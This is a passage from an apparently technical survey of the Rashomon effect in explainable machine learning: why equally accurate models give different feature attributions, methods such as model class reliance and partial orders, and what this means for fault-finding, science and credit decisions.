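With a hundred times as much data, the standard deviation of the score falls only from 1 to about 0.78. Sampling was the largest source of variance at first, but its contribution has almost disappeared. The model class and the seed account for about 83% of the remaining variance, which suggests, but does not establish, that most of the ambiguity comes from how people build models.

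That conclusion does not follow. Suppose income and another feature are identical, and each training run relies entirely on one of them, chosen by the seed. The score for income is then 1 in half of the runs and 0 in the other half, a variance of 0.25. The experiment would attribute all of this variance to the seed and none to the redundancy, because the redundancy was the same in every run. Yet without the redundancy, the seed could not have had this effect on equally good models, so the experiment can measure what selects an explanation but not what makes several possible.

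To learn about the redundancy, the researchers would have to make the problem itself a factor, which they could do by repeating everything without the second feature. If the loss stayed the same and the seed's variance fell from 0.25 to almost zero, they would know that redundancy had caused the seed's effect. If the variance barely changed, something else would be the cause, perhaps how the models respond to inputs unlike the training data. The most important result is the change in the seed's effect between the two versions of the problem, which a list of separate shares leaves out.

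The shares apply only to the choices included in the experiment. Replacing one of the three model classes with a near copy of another would usually reduce the share attributed to model class, although the problem stayed the same. Researchers should also check the assumption about sample size by repeating the experiment at several sizes, since more data may constrain training and so reduce the effect of the seed.

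*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) applied this type of analysis to systems that automatically describe what a language model's components respond to and then score the descriptions, rather than to feature attributions. On Apertus-8B, paraphrasing accounted for 5% of the variance in one score and 57% in another. The choice of text corpus accounted for 23% to 46%, depending on the score. If the shares vary this much between scores for the same model, there is little reason to expect a universal figure for how much explanation ambiguity comes from the seed or the data.

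### Which studies ran which tests

The noise column below is nearly empty. Semenova et al. studied how noise affects the size of the Rashomon set, but not whether less noise makes feature attributions agree. Loncour et al. and *The Explainability Illusion* come closest to the missing experiment because they varied the seed as well as the task or the data. But neither removed a redundant feature to see whether the seed then lost its effect.

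"Partly" means that a test covered only some of the relevant sources or lacked a clean comparison, and a dash means that the results discussed here include no such test. The table leaves out studies that varied only the explainer or the tolerance.

| Study | More data | Noise changed | Features or data changed | Several classes, same inputs | Seeds separated | Known process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
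| Ein-Dor and colleagues | partly | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Kim | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Statnikov and Aliferis | yes | – | yes | – | – | yes |
| Semenova and colleagues | – | partly | – | – | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | – | – | yes | – | – | yes |
| Rudin and colleagues | – | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Zhong and colleagues | – | – | – | yes | – | yes |
| Müller and colleagues | – | – | – | – | partly | – |
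| *The Attribution Impossibility* | – | – | – | yes | partly | – |
| Spieker and colleagues | – | – | – | partly | – | – |
| Gross and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Apicella and colleagues | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Hwang and colleagues | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Poiret and colleagues | yes | – | – | yes | – | – |
| *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
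| *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Thackshanaramana B | – | – | – | yes | partly | – |
| *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Loncour and colleagues | – | – | partly | – | partly | – |
| *The Explainability Illusion* | – | – | yes | – | partly | partly |

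## Measuring importance across all good models

An analyst who cannot remove the ambiguity can still look for what the good models have in common. If every model in the Rashomon set relies heavily on the same feature, it matters little which of them training produces. Researchers have developed several ways to check for such agreement, all of which summarize the whole set instead of explaining a single model.

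### The lowest and highest reliance

The simplest summary is a range. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, start from the measure in the earlier FICO table, the factor by which a model's loss grows when an analyst shuffles one feature:

MR(f) = loss of f after shuffling / loss of f before shuffling

They call this ratio the *model reliance*. *Model class reliance* is its range over the Rashomon set:

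MCR(ε) = [ lowest MR(f), highest MR(f) ] over all f in R(ε)

In the two-feature example, the ratios for a model with weights w₁ and w₂ are

reliance on x₁ = 1 + 2w₁(1 − rw₂) / L(f)

reliance on x₂ = 1 + 2rw₂(1 − w₁) / L(f)

The table uses a correlation of 0.95, a noise variance of 1 and a tolerance of 0.05.

| Weights of the model | Loss | Reliance on x₁ | Reliance on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
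| (0.284, 0.680) | 1.05 | 1.19 | 1.88 |
| (1.716, −0.680) | 1.05 | 6.38 | 1.88 |
| Range over these three | | 1.19 to 6.38 | 1.00 to 1.88 |
| Range over the whole Rashomon set | | 1.18 to 6.44 | 0.98 to 1.90 |

Shuffling x₁ raises the loss of every good model by at least 18%, while some good models don't use x₂ at all. So a linear model must use x₁ to be good, although the ranking of the two features is undetermined at this tolerance. At a correlation of 0.99, x₁ is no longer necessary, because one of the good models uses only x₂.

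Shuffling x₁ also creates combinations of x₁ and x₂ that rarely occur in the data. Fisher and colleagues therefore define a conditional version, which exchanges values of x₁ only between cases with the same x₂. For the model (1, 0), this lowers the reliance on x₁ from 3 to about 1.2, because x₂ contains most of the information in x₁. An analyst has to choose between the two versions, as with the two versions of SHAP.

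According to Fisher and colleagues, model class reliance "aims to reflect the nature of the prediction problem itself". Its range covers every good model in the class, including those that no training run would reach, so it is not an artifact of the random seed or of when training stops. But it still depends on the model class and the tolerance.

The researchers applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that produces risk scores. Because the tool's workings are secret, they fitted flexible models to its published scores and calculated how much a good imitation could rely on race, sex and features that might stand in for them. These features were probably not the main factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one good imitation relies on them as much as the real tool does, and outsiders cannot check that assumption.

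### Resampling the data

The range can vary widely from one sample to the next. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 new samples from a simulated dataset of 124 cases and found the Rashomon set of decision trees for each. The smallest set had ten trees and the largest more than ten thousand. They measured reliance as a difference between losses, so 0 means no reliance. For one feature, the range ran from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample, which suggests that a good model doesn't have to rely on it, and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, which suggests that every good model does.

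Their remedy is to combine the results from many samples into one distribution:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original cases, with replacement.
2. Find the Rashomon set for the new dataset.
3. Compute the feature's importance in every model in that set.
4. For each value k, record the share of models in which the importance is at most k.
5. Repeat these steps many times and average the shares.

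The result is the *Rashomon importance distribution*:

RID(k) = average over resampled datasets of [ share of good models with importance at most k ]

Each resampled dataset counts equally, however many good models it has. Suppose 8 of 10 good models rely on a feature in one resample, and 300 of 1,000 do in another. The distribution gives the average of 80% and 30%, which is 55%. Pooling all the models would give about 30%, because the second resample has 100 times as many models as the first.

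Resampling imitates the variation between samples from the same population, so the distribution reflects both the choice among good models and sampling error. In four simulations where Donnelly and colleagues knew the true process, an interval based on one dataset contained the feature's true importance in 95% of tests on new data. The intervals also agreed more closely across independent datasets than ranges that ignored sampling error.

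Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes that predict high levels of HIV RNA in infected cells, using 14,614 cells and 100 features. The gene LINC00486, which nobody had linked to HIV before, ranked first. On average, 78.4% of the good trees relied on it. They treat this as strong evidence that good models need the gene, but in 96.2% of the resamples the range of reliance included 0, so at least one good tree did not need it. The gene is better described as one that most good trees use. The cells also came from only two donors, so resampling them cannot show how much the result would vary between patients.

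The percentages also depend on whether equivalent trees count once or several times. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* notes that complicated functions tend to have more duplicates than simple ones. The paper keeps one tree for each distinct pattern of predictions, which would also be sensible before computing an importance distribution.

To draw conclusions about the process that generated the data, Donnelly and colleagues assume that models with loss close to that of the true process also have similar variable importance. This assumption fails under exact redundancy, the clearest case of inherent ambiguity. In the earlier example with two Markov boundaries, the model that uses only B has the lowest possible loss even if A is the cause.

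### Features missing from the data

A feature can also look unimportant because another is missing from the data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips. For 80% of people the outcome equals x₁, and for the other 20% it equals x₂, but nobody recorded who belongs to which group. Predicting x₁ for everyone gives an error rate of 10%, since it is wrong for half of the smaller group. Predicting x₂ for everyone gives 40%. An analyst who considers only models with an error rate near 10% would conclude that x₂ hardly matters, although it alone determines the outcome for a fifth of the people.

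The 2025 extension of the method, *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, deals with this by raising the tolerance. If we knew the hidden feature, we could split the true function into one rule for each of its values, as with the two groups above. A Rashomon set that reaches an error rate of 40% contains both rules. The lowest and highest importance in this wider set then give bounds on the true importance:

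[ lowest importance − τ − α, highest importance + τ + α ]

Here α allows for sampling error, and τ allows for the possibility that the measured features are distributed differently in the hidden groups, which can change the features' importance.

The analyst has to supply both τ and the highest loss that any of the hidden rules might have. The analyst cannot estimate either from the data, because both concern a feature nobody measured. In tests on four datasets where researchers deliberately hid a feature, the bounds contained the true importance more often than the target rate of 80%. But the researchers knew the correct values of both quantities and used them. The tests therefore confirm the mathematics but don't show how well an analyst could guess these values. In practice, it makes more sense to try a range of values and see when a conclusion changes.

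### Ranking features only when good models agree

We cannot always determine which feature matters more from a separate range for each feature. Suppose one model has reliances of 1.3 and 1.2 on two features, and another has 2.0 and 1.9. The features' ranges overlap, although both models rely more on the first feature. To find such agreement, we have to compare the features within each model.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, do this for explanations of single predictions. They rank feature i below feature j only if every good model does:

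|φᵢ(f, x)| ≤ |φⱼ(f, x)| for all f in R(ε)

Two features stay unranked if good models disagree about which is more important, and the remaining rankings form a *partial order*. The order also excludes any feature whose attribution is positive in some good models and negative in others. In the two-feature example, x₂ would be excluded at any positive tolerance, because some good models give it a positive weight and others a negative one.

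Their first example has four features. The true function treats x₁ and x₂ alike, gives x₃ a smaller role at the input they explain, and ignores x₄. They trained five neural networks, all of which predicted well. Four ranked x₂ above x₁, and the one that did not was the second most accurate of the five. Averaging the SHAP values put x₂ first, with 4.65 against 3.90, as did averaging the ranks. The partial order places both x₁ and x₂ above x₃, does not rank x₁ against x₂, and omits x₄, which matches the true function.

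An average of several models' attributions may also fail to describe any of those models. For explainers such as SHAP, it is the attribution of a combined model that averages their predictions. In this example the combined model predicted better than any of the five networks, but an organisation that uses one of the five would be explaining a model it does not use if it reported the average. If the class allows only models with one feature, the average of a model that uses A and a model that uses B describes no model in the class. Averaged ranks need not match any model, even a combined one.

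Laberge and colleagues also explained the COMPAS scores of two men. A 22-year-old Black man with no previous offences had a score of 6, and a 54-year-old white man with three previous offences had a score of 3. The best-fitting model attributed part of the difference to race. When they included all models with a loss up to 2% higher, some gave race a negative attribution, so the full set did not support the claim that race raised the younger man's score. In every model, age raised his score and no feature mattered more. As in the work of Fisher and colleagues, these models imitate COMPAS, so these shared results do not establish how COMPAS itself works.

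Agreement does not guarantee accuracy either. In a dataset of house prices, all good models agreed that overall quality was the main reason for one house's high predicted price. The house had sold for $466,000, but none of these models predicted more than $415,000.

The number of rankings that survive can only fall as the tolerance rises. Laberge and colleagues suggest plotting this decline and choosing a tolerance that could be raised slightly with little effect. For the house prices, they compared three model classes with similar test errors and chose the one in which agreement declined most slowly. Surprisingly, agreement fell fastest in the simplest class. Choosing a class this way produces more rankings, but the analyst should report that other classes predicted about as well and would have supported fewer.

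### Listing the good models or sampling them

All of these methods need access to the Rashomon set. For linear models with squared error, a formula gives the highest and lowest importance exactly. For sparse decision trees, a computer can list every member of the set, because a small tree has only a few yes-or-no splits and the number of possible trees is finite. The TreeFARMS algorithm avoids building most of these trees by discarding any partly built tree that is certain to exceed the permitted loss, along with every tree that could grow from it.

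Nobody can list all the good neural networks in this way, because their weights vary continuously and their loss has many separate low points. Fisher and colleagues describe calculating model class reliance for neural networks as an open problem. Researchers usually train several networks and keep the good ones, as in the driving study.

A sample of this kind can miss disagreement by chance. If 2% of the networks that training produces rank two features in the opposite order, there is a 0.98³², or 52%, chance that 32 networks will all agree. Training more networks reduces this risk, but it won't find good networks that the training procedure never reaches.

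A better approach is to search for disagreement directly. Fisher and colleagues suggest using optimisation to make a model's reliance on a feature as high or as low as possible while keeping its loss within the tolerance. One good model that ignores the feature refutes the claim that all good models need it. If the search finds none, the claim remains unproven, because a better search might find one.

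For random forests, which average the predictions of many trees, Laberge and colleagues trained 1,000 trees and considered every forest containing at least a minimum number of them, chosen to guarantee that every forest met the tolerance. The calculation is fast because the lowest possible attribution is the average of the smallest values among the trees. However, these forests are only part of the Rashomon set. Laberge and colleagues call this a conservative estimate, but leaving out good models makes agreement easier to reach, so the partial order may contain rankings that the full set would not support.

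Even a complete list is complete only for one sample. Some models that belong in the population's Rashomon set will have had bad luck in the data and missed the cutoff. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* proves how far an analyst must raise the cutoff to include them. If the loss is the error rate, the margin is

√( ln(C/δ) / 2n )

where C is an upper limit on the number of good models, n is the number of cases, and δ is the accepted risk of missing one. With 10,000 cases, a million models and a 10% risk, the margin is 2.8 percentage points. The analyst must also allow for the penalty on large trees that listing algorithms require. In the paper's experiments, lists without these corrections left out models that belonged in the set at every sample size, up to 500,000 cases.

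The same paper cites two advances from 2025 that widen the range of suitable model classes. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* extends the approach to deeper trees, and *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* approximates the set for a type of neural network that classifies images by comparing their parts with learned examples. Neither method can list all the good networks of an ordinary architecture.

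### How the answer changes for the FICO data

The FICO credit data show how much these summaries depend on the tolerance. Rudin and colleagues measured reliances for the four models compared earlier, and the table gives their range among the models whose accuracy is within one or two percentage points of the best.

| Tolerance | Models included | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of revolving credit in use |
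|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | additive, logistic | 1.01 to 1.02 | 1.02 to 1.08 | 1.00 to 1.23 |
| 2 points | all four | 1.01 to 1.18 | 1.01 to 1.08 | 1.00 to 1.23 |

The external risk estimate, a score that banks often buy from outside agencies, seems almost irrelevant with a tolerance of one point but may be very important with a tolerance of two. We can't determine from the data which models belong in the narrower set, because each accuracy has a margin of error of about two points. The true ranges may also be much wider, since these are only four models.

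The model class matters just as much. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* examined the Rashomon set of shallow decision trees for the same data and found that every nearly optimal tree relied on the external risk estimate. The additive model barely relies on this score, yet it had the highest accuracy of the seven models that Rudin and colleagues tested, so the result for trees doesn't show that a bank needs the score. A likely reason for the difference is that a shallow tree checks only a few features for each applicant and so benefits from a score that already summarises many others, while an additive model can combine those features itself.

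The researchers also calculated how good a missing feature would have to be to replace the score. The best tree had an error rate of 29%. Once the permitted error rate rose to 32%, the bounds no longer excluded an importance of zero, even with τ set to 0. The researchers conclude that more interpretable features could easily replace the score, so that banks could give applicants more useful feedback. But nobody has identified or measured such a feature, so the calculation shows only that the data do not rule this out. The additive model is better evidence that banks could manage without the score, because it predicts at least as well while drawing almost entirely on other features already in the data.

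## What explanations can and cannot validate

Whether explanations from different models need to agree depends on their purpose, as Hancox-Li points out. For the FICO data, shallow decision trees rely on the external risk estimate, while an additive model that predicts at least as well barely uses it. An engineer inspecting one of the trees for faults can disregard the additive model, but an economist who wants to know whether the estimate matters for default has to consider both. A bank that owes a rejected applicant a reason can describe its own model truthfully, though an equally good model would have led to a different reason.

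### Checking one model for faults

If a bank wants to know how its own model works, an explanation of another model cannot show that the explanation of its own is wrong. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) cites an experiment in which two credit-scoring models made exactly the same predictions, but one relied on gender and the other on income and tax payments. A bank that uses the gender-based model cannot defend itself by pointing to the other, which only shows that the bank could have avoided using gender. Errors in the explainer still matter, because they can hide a fault in the model or indicate one that does not exist.

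*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests how well explanations reveal a common fault, reliance on a *spurious signal*. Such a signal predicts the outcome in the training data but has no meaningful connection with it. The paper's example is a network meant to detect arthritis in knee X-rays that relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

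The researchers planted the signals themselves, so they knew what a good explanation should reveal. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of everyone who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate bone age. They also planted striped patterns and blurred backgrounds, and used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs for other tasks.

To confirm that a network relied on a signal, they added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the signal. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. They then examined three situations:

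- *Known signal.* The image contains the signal, and the network relies on it. A good explanation highlights the signal.
- *Unknown signal.* The user has only ordinary images. An explanation can warn the user only if it looks different for spurious and normal networks.
- *False alarm.* The image contains the signal, but the network does not rely on it. A good explanation leaves the signal out.

When the researchers knew what to look for, feature attributions revealed the tag and the stripes. So did TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. Both were less effective for the blur. No method reliably revealed an unknown signal, and attributions were prone to false alarms.

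Even a perfect explainer can fail to reveal an unknown signal. Suppose a model's score is x + 5t, where x has a standard deviation of 1, and t is 1 if the image has a tag and 0 otherwise. If 2% of images have a tag, interventional SHAP attributes 5 × (1 − 0.02) = 4.9 to the tag in tagged images and 5 × (0 − 0.02) = −0.1 in untagged ones. Both attributions are correct, but an engineer who looks only at untagged images sees a negligible contribution from a feature that can overturn almost any prediction.

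Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, and others saw only the predictions. None of the explanations helped unwarned participants detect that the classifier relied on a spurious signal. Among those who were warned, only TCAV helped, and only when the signal was visible.

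These results suggest that explanations are better for following up a suspicion than for finding a fault nobody suspects. Adebayo and colleagues advise users to compute attributions on images that contain the suspected signal, for the class they think it is linked to. An engineer with such images can also skip the explanation, add the signal, and see whether the prediction changes, as the researchers did to identify spurious networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend querying the model directly.

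*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare all types of explainers when the spurious signal is unknown and argues that some may be effective. But in this kind of research, the experimenter knows which networks are faulty. An engineer usually has one network and no certified normal one to compare it with.

### Differences that the task does not reveal

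Comparing models is still useful to someone who has to choose one. Gross and colleagues found different explanations for identical behaviour in a simulated taxi service, where the taxi has to pick up and deliver passengers without running out of fuel. Of the 100 networks they trained to complete five jobs, 82 behaved identically and always completed all five, but the explanations ranked fuel as the second most important feature for some of these networks and the taxi's position second for others.

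The researchers then gave five of these networks more jobs than they had trained for. The table shows how often each completed all of them.

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
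| Majority vote of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The training task ended after five jobs, so the data did not determine what a network would do after that. With seven jobs, one of these networks always succeeded and two always failed, though no test on the original task could have distinguished them.

Attributions can sometimes reveal such differences in advance. In the two-feature example, the models (1, 0) and (0.284, 0.680) predict almost equally well at a correlation of 0.95. If the features become independent, the first model's loss stays at 1, but the second's rises from 1.05 to about 1.98. Interventional SHAP shows this risk because it attributes most of the second model's prediction to x₂, which does not affect the outcome. Conditional SHAP barely shows it, because its attributions for the two models are nearly the same. Interventional SHAP is therefore the better choice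 for an analyst worried about changing conditions, even though it makes the models look more ambiguous on the original data.

The taxi experiment does not establish that attributions gave such a warning, because Gross and colleagues did not test whether networks with very different attributions diverged more than networks with similar ones. They leave the link between attributions and particular changes to future work. They also suggest that divergence under new conditions provides an objective way to judge explanations. Divergence can be used to choose between networks, but it does not show whether an explanation is accurate, since an explanation can accurately describe a fragile network.

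They also recommend combining the networks. A majority vote did as well as the best single network up to seven jobs. With eight jobs, it always failed, while a network picked at random would have succeeded 4.6% of the time. A looser combination allowed any action that at least one network would take, and it still contained a way to complete ten jobs every time. But finding it required a program that could search the possible outcomes, which is harder outside a simulation.

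### Learning about the world

Someone who wants to learn about the world has to consider other models that predict well. If two models predict equally well and only one relies on a feature, the data do not establish that the feature matters. Many researchers nevertheless draw conclusions about the world from a single model. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, and judged that 42.5% treated explanations of a model as evidence about the world, such as why customers leave. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers from leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest.

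Their simulations show how risky this is. On average, both explainers recovered the true relationships well. But on the worst of the 81 datasets, the correlation between SHAP's importance ranking and the true one fell to about 0.5, and LIME got the direction of effects right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Higher accuracy helped but was not enough. An extra five percentage points of accuracy raised SHAP's score for direction by about ten points, but on one dataset, ten models with accuracies within three points of one another ranked the same feature anywhere from first to 11th out of 20.

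The true relationships in real data are unknown, so Wang and colleagues tested whether the level of agreement among good models could warn of inaccurate explanations. For each dataset, they measured how similar the ten best models' importance rankings were and how often those models made the same predictions. The table gives the correlation between each kind of agreement and how well the explanations matched the truth.

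| Explainer | Kind of agreement | Correlation with correct importance ranking | Correlation with correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | explanations | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| SHAP | predictions | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| LIME | explanations | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| LIME | predictions | 0.02 | 0.13 |

For SHAP, agreement between explanations accounts for about 63% of the variation in how accurate the importance ranking is, but only 11% of the variation in how accurate the direction is, meaning whether raising a feature raises or lowers the outcome. Part of the reason may be that this measure of agreement ignores signs. An analyst should therefore distrust any one model's ranking when good models disagree about which features matter most. Agreement on the ranking, however, is only weak evidence that the directions are right.

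The simulations also favoured the explainers, because the models had access to every feature that affected the outcome. With real data, good models can agree because they share a bias. In the earlier example, x₁ and x₂ are imperfect measurements of an unmeasured variable u, which drives the outcome. Without u, every linear model within 5% of the best loss gives x₁ a positive weight. Higher x₁ does go with a higher outcome, but raising x₁ without changing u would not affect the outcome. Summaries over the whole Rashomon set have the same weakness, since they cover only models of the measured features.

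Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. In their example, Zhang and Luo used SHAP to find features that might affect whether restaurants survive, then estimated the effects with causal forests, which are designed for that purpose. This is sensible, but causal forests normally require data on any important common causes of the feature and the outcome. If one may be missing, an experiment is more convincing.

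### Explanations of next year's harvest

An explanation that is supposed to describe the world should hold in new conditions. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026), in *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable*, tested this with maize trials. Their historical data contained 107,399 observations from about 270 combinations of place and year. They described the conditions with 16 quantities, such as heat and soil water, and used these to explain both the average yield and the *genetic response*, measured as the slope of yield along the main axis of genetic variation among the plants.

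Each explanation was a list of 16 signed numbers, one per quantity. A regression supplied the signs, and SHAP values from boosted trees helped determine the weights. The researchers derived one explanation from five years of trials and another from the following year, then compared the two by cosine similarity, where 1 means identical proportions. They did this for every year from 2019 to 2023. For 2024, they fixed the method in advance.

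| Outcome | Median similarity, 2019–2023 | Range, 2019–2023 | Similarity, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yield | 0.83 | 0.74 to 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Genetic response | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.82 | 0.27 |

They had also predicted the 2024 result for average yield, at 0.83 with an 80% interval from 0.76 to 0.94, and the result fell within that interval. They made no such prediction for the genetic response because the earlier values varied too much.

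Measurement noise cannot fully account for the poor results. Resampling data from the same period hardly changed the explanation of the genetic response. For the target years 2020 to 2023, explanations from different resamples had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.95, but the similarity to the next year's explanation was only 0.01 to 0.36. Better measurement did not lead to better results either. The genetic response was more reliable in 2020 than in 2019 (the correlation between estimates from two halves of the plants was 0.80 instead of 0.35), but the similarity to the earlier explanation fell from 0.82 to 0.01.

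The random seed was not the cause either. Across five runs with different boosted-tree seeds, the 2024 similarity for the genetic response averaged 0.265, with a standard deviation of 0.008. An analyst who checked only seeds and resamples would have trusted the explanation.

The way researchers divide the data also matters. When Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi divided the trials at random, so that both parts contained the same years, the median similarity for the genetic response rose from 0.30 to 0.51, while the median for average yield fell slightly. A random split can therefore make a detailed claim look more reproducible than it will be in future years.

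Detailed claims do not always fail. When the target was grain moisture instead of yield, the median similarity was 0.91 for the average and 0.86 for the genetic response. The audit covers only one crop and a few years, and the 2024 explanations, each with 16 numbers, are based on only 22 environments. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi do not claim to know whether the relationships changed or the estimates were too imprecise to match.

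If the relationships changed, each year was a new prediction problem, and even complete agreement among models of the earlier years could not have revealed this. The remedy would be to collect data from more years. More plots in the same fields and seasons would make each year's explanation more precise, but would not show how the explanation varies with the weather.

### Giving reasons to an applicant

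Applicants refused credit usually want to know what counted against them, and perhaps what they could change. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) measured how often these reasons would change if a company switched to an equally good model. The study explained predictions for 1,000 people in each of three datasets, two on credit and one on car-insurance claims.

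For every dataset, they compared two groups of models. For the first group, they trained 100 models with the best settings they had found, varying only the random seed. For the second, they trained 1,224 models, including logistic regressions and two kinds of neural networks, and kept the best 36. They computed SHAP explanations for all the models using the same random samples, so differences in the samples could not cause the explanations to disagree.

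They counted two explanations as different if their top three features, or the signs of those features, differed. They also counted contradictions, in which a feature in either top three raised the predicted risk under one model and lowered it under the other. The table gives the results for SHAP with a background of 100 cases.

| Dataset | Top three differ, only seed varies | Top three differ, settings also vary | Contradiction, only seed varies | Contradiction, settings also vary |
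|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 51.1% | 79.4% | 2.3% | 36.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 35.6% | 59.9% | 2.4% | 11.1% |
| Safe Driver (insurance) | 43.4% | 76.6% | 0.2% | 13.0% |

Fixing the model class and settings removed most of the contradictions, but the top three still differed in between a third and a half of comparisons. The models in the second group were also trained on different parts of the data, so their settings were not the only additional source of disagreement. The explainer also affected the results. Comparing each applicant with a single average applicant instead of 100 real ones raised the rate of contradictions between seeds on UCI Credit Card from 2.3% to 7.9%.

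The decisions were more stable. If a company accepted half of all applicants, two models made different decisions about an applicant between 4.35% and 12.7% of the time, depending on the setting. Even if the reasons differed in all of those cases, more than a fifth of comparisons would still show the same decision made for different reasons.

A company cannot easily tell which applicants this affects, even by checking where the models' predictions differ. On two of the datasets, disagreement about the prediction had practically no relationship to disagreement about the explanation, and on Give Me Some Credit the relationship was weak to moderate. Brunet and colleagues advise companies to be explicit about what an explanation covers. They also warn that an explanation may be useless or even harmful to an applicant if the company does not guarantee how long it will keep the model. Someone who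 pays off a loan because the explanation listed it as a problem may later be assessed with a new model in which the loan makes no difference.

### Explanation and justification

A truthful account of how a model reached its result does not justify using that model. Black and colleagues argue that accuracy used to provide the justification, because people assumed one model was the most accurate. If several are equally accurate, a rejected loan applicant can reasonably ask why the bank did not choose one that would have accepted them, or one that would have rejected them for reasons that were easier to act on.

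According to Black and colleagues, US credit law requires lenders to give the main reasons for refusing credit. Lenders must justify how they make decisions only if they face a claim that their method disadvantages a protected group. The law is still meant to discourage arbitrary decisions, because lenders who have to give reasons are expected to take more care.

Black and colleagues propose that developers write a *meta-rule*, a list of requirements that a model must meet in addition to accuracy, with a reason for each. For a loan model, the rule might require that the model be over 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity, and have similar rates of correct approval across demographic groups. Developers should also record practical limits, such as the time and money available to search for alternatives. If several models meet the requirements, the company can combine their predictions.

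With a meta-rule, the bank can tell applicants why it chose this model, but the rule does not make the explanation unique, because models that satisfy it may still rely on different features. A company that has already compared the explanations could write a rule to fit the one it likes best, so it should settle the rule first. It should also check the decisions as well as the reasons, because Black and colleagues warn that a developer can search for a model with harmless-looking reasons that preserves the same troubling pattern of decisions.

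Black and colleagues discuss an argument by Creel and Hellman that an arbitrary choice of model wrongs an applicant only when the same system shuts that person out everywhere. On this view, a borrower who can try another lender with a different model has less to complain about. The number of lenders using the same model would then matter more than the reasons any one of them gives.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases certain decisions on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes most credit scoring. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. EU or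 national law can restrict this right, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

Article 86 does not prescribe SHAP or any other explainer. It also does not require the organisation to look for equally accurate models, disclose what their explanations would have been, or prove that its own model was the best choice. An organisation could therefore comply by accurately describing one model, without answering the question that Black and colleagues raise.

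Under the original Act, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so its practical effect before then is uncertain.

### Matching the remedy to the source

The best response to disagreement depends on both its source and the purpose of the explanation.

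| Source | Checking a model | Learning about the world | Giving reasons for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sample | test the model on new cases | collect more data, including from new places and years | warn that retraining may change the reasons |
| Redundant features or a missing variable | test cases in which the features no longer move together | measure something new or run an experiment, and report several explanations until then | choose among the models by a stated rule, such as a preference for features that applicants can change |
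| Training choices | check the deployed model again after each retraining | improve the training, vary the seed, and report which results persist | keep one model for a stated period and record why the organisation chose it |
| Random error in the explainer | use more samples | use more samples | use enough samples that a rerun gives the same main reasons |
| Explainers with different estimands | fix an estimand that describes the model's behaviour | fix an estimand that describes the data, and do not treat it as a causal effect | fix one estimand for all applicants and explain what it means |

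A remedy that suits one purpose can do harm in another. A bank that keeps one trained model ensures that two applicants with the same data receive the same reasons, provided the explainer is also stable, but a scientist who does the same hides the fact that another run would have supported a different conclusion. More data can help the scientist, but it does not change a model already in use, and an engineer who retrains on the larger dataset has to check the new model.

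Reporting several explanations gives a scientist a fair picture of what the data leave open. It could confuse an applicant, though, because reasons from models the bank did not use played no part in the refusal. The bank can instead give its actual reasons and add that an equally accurate model might have relied on others.

### Asking what reasons a good model could have

Spieker and colleagues conclude from their driving study that researchers should ask, "What are the possible reasons a good model could have for this prediction?" rather than why a particular model made it. They suggest building a consensus explanation from the features that are most consistently important across good models, and using the variation among explanations as a measure of uncertainty.

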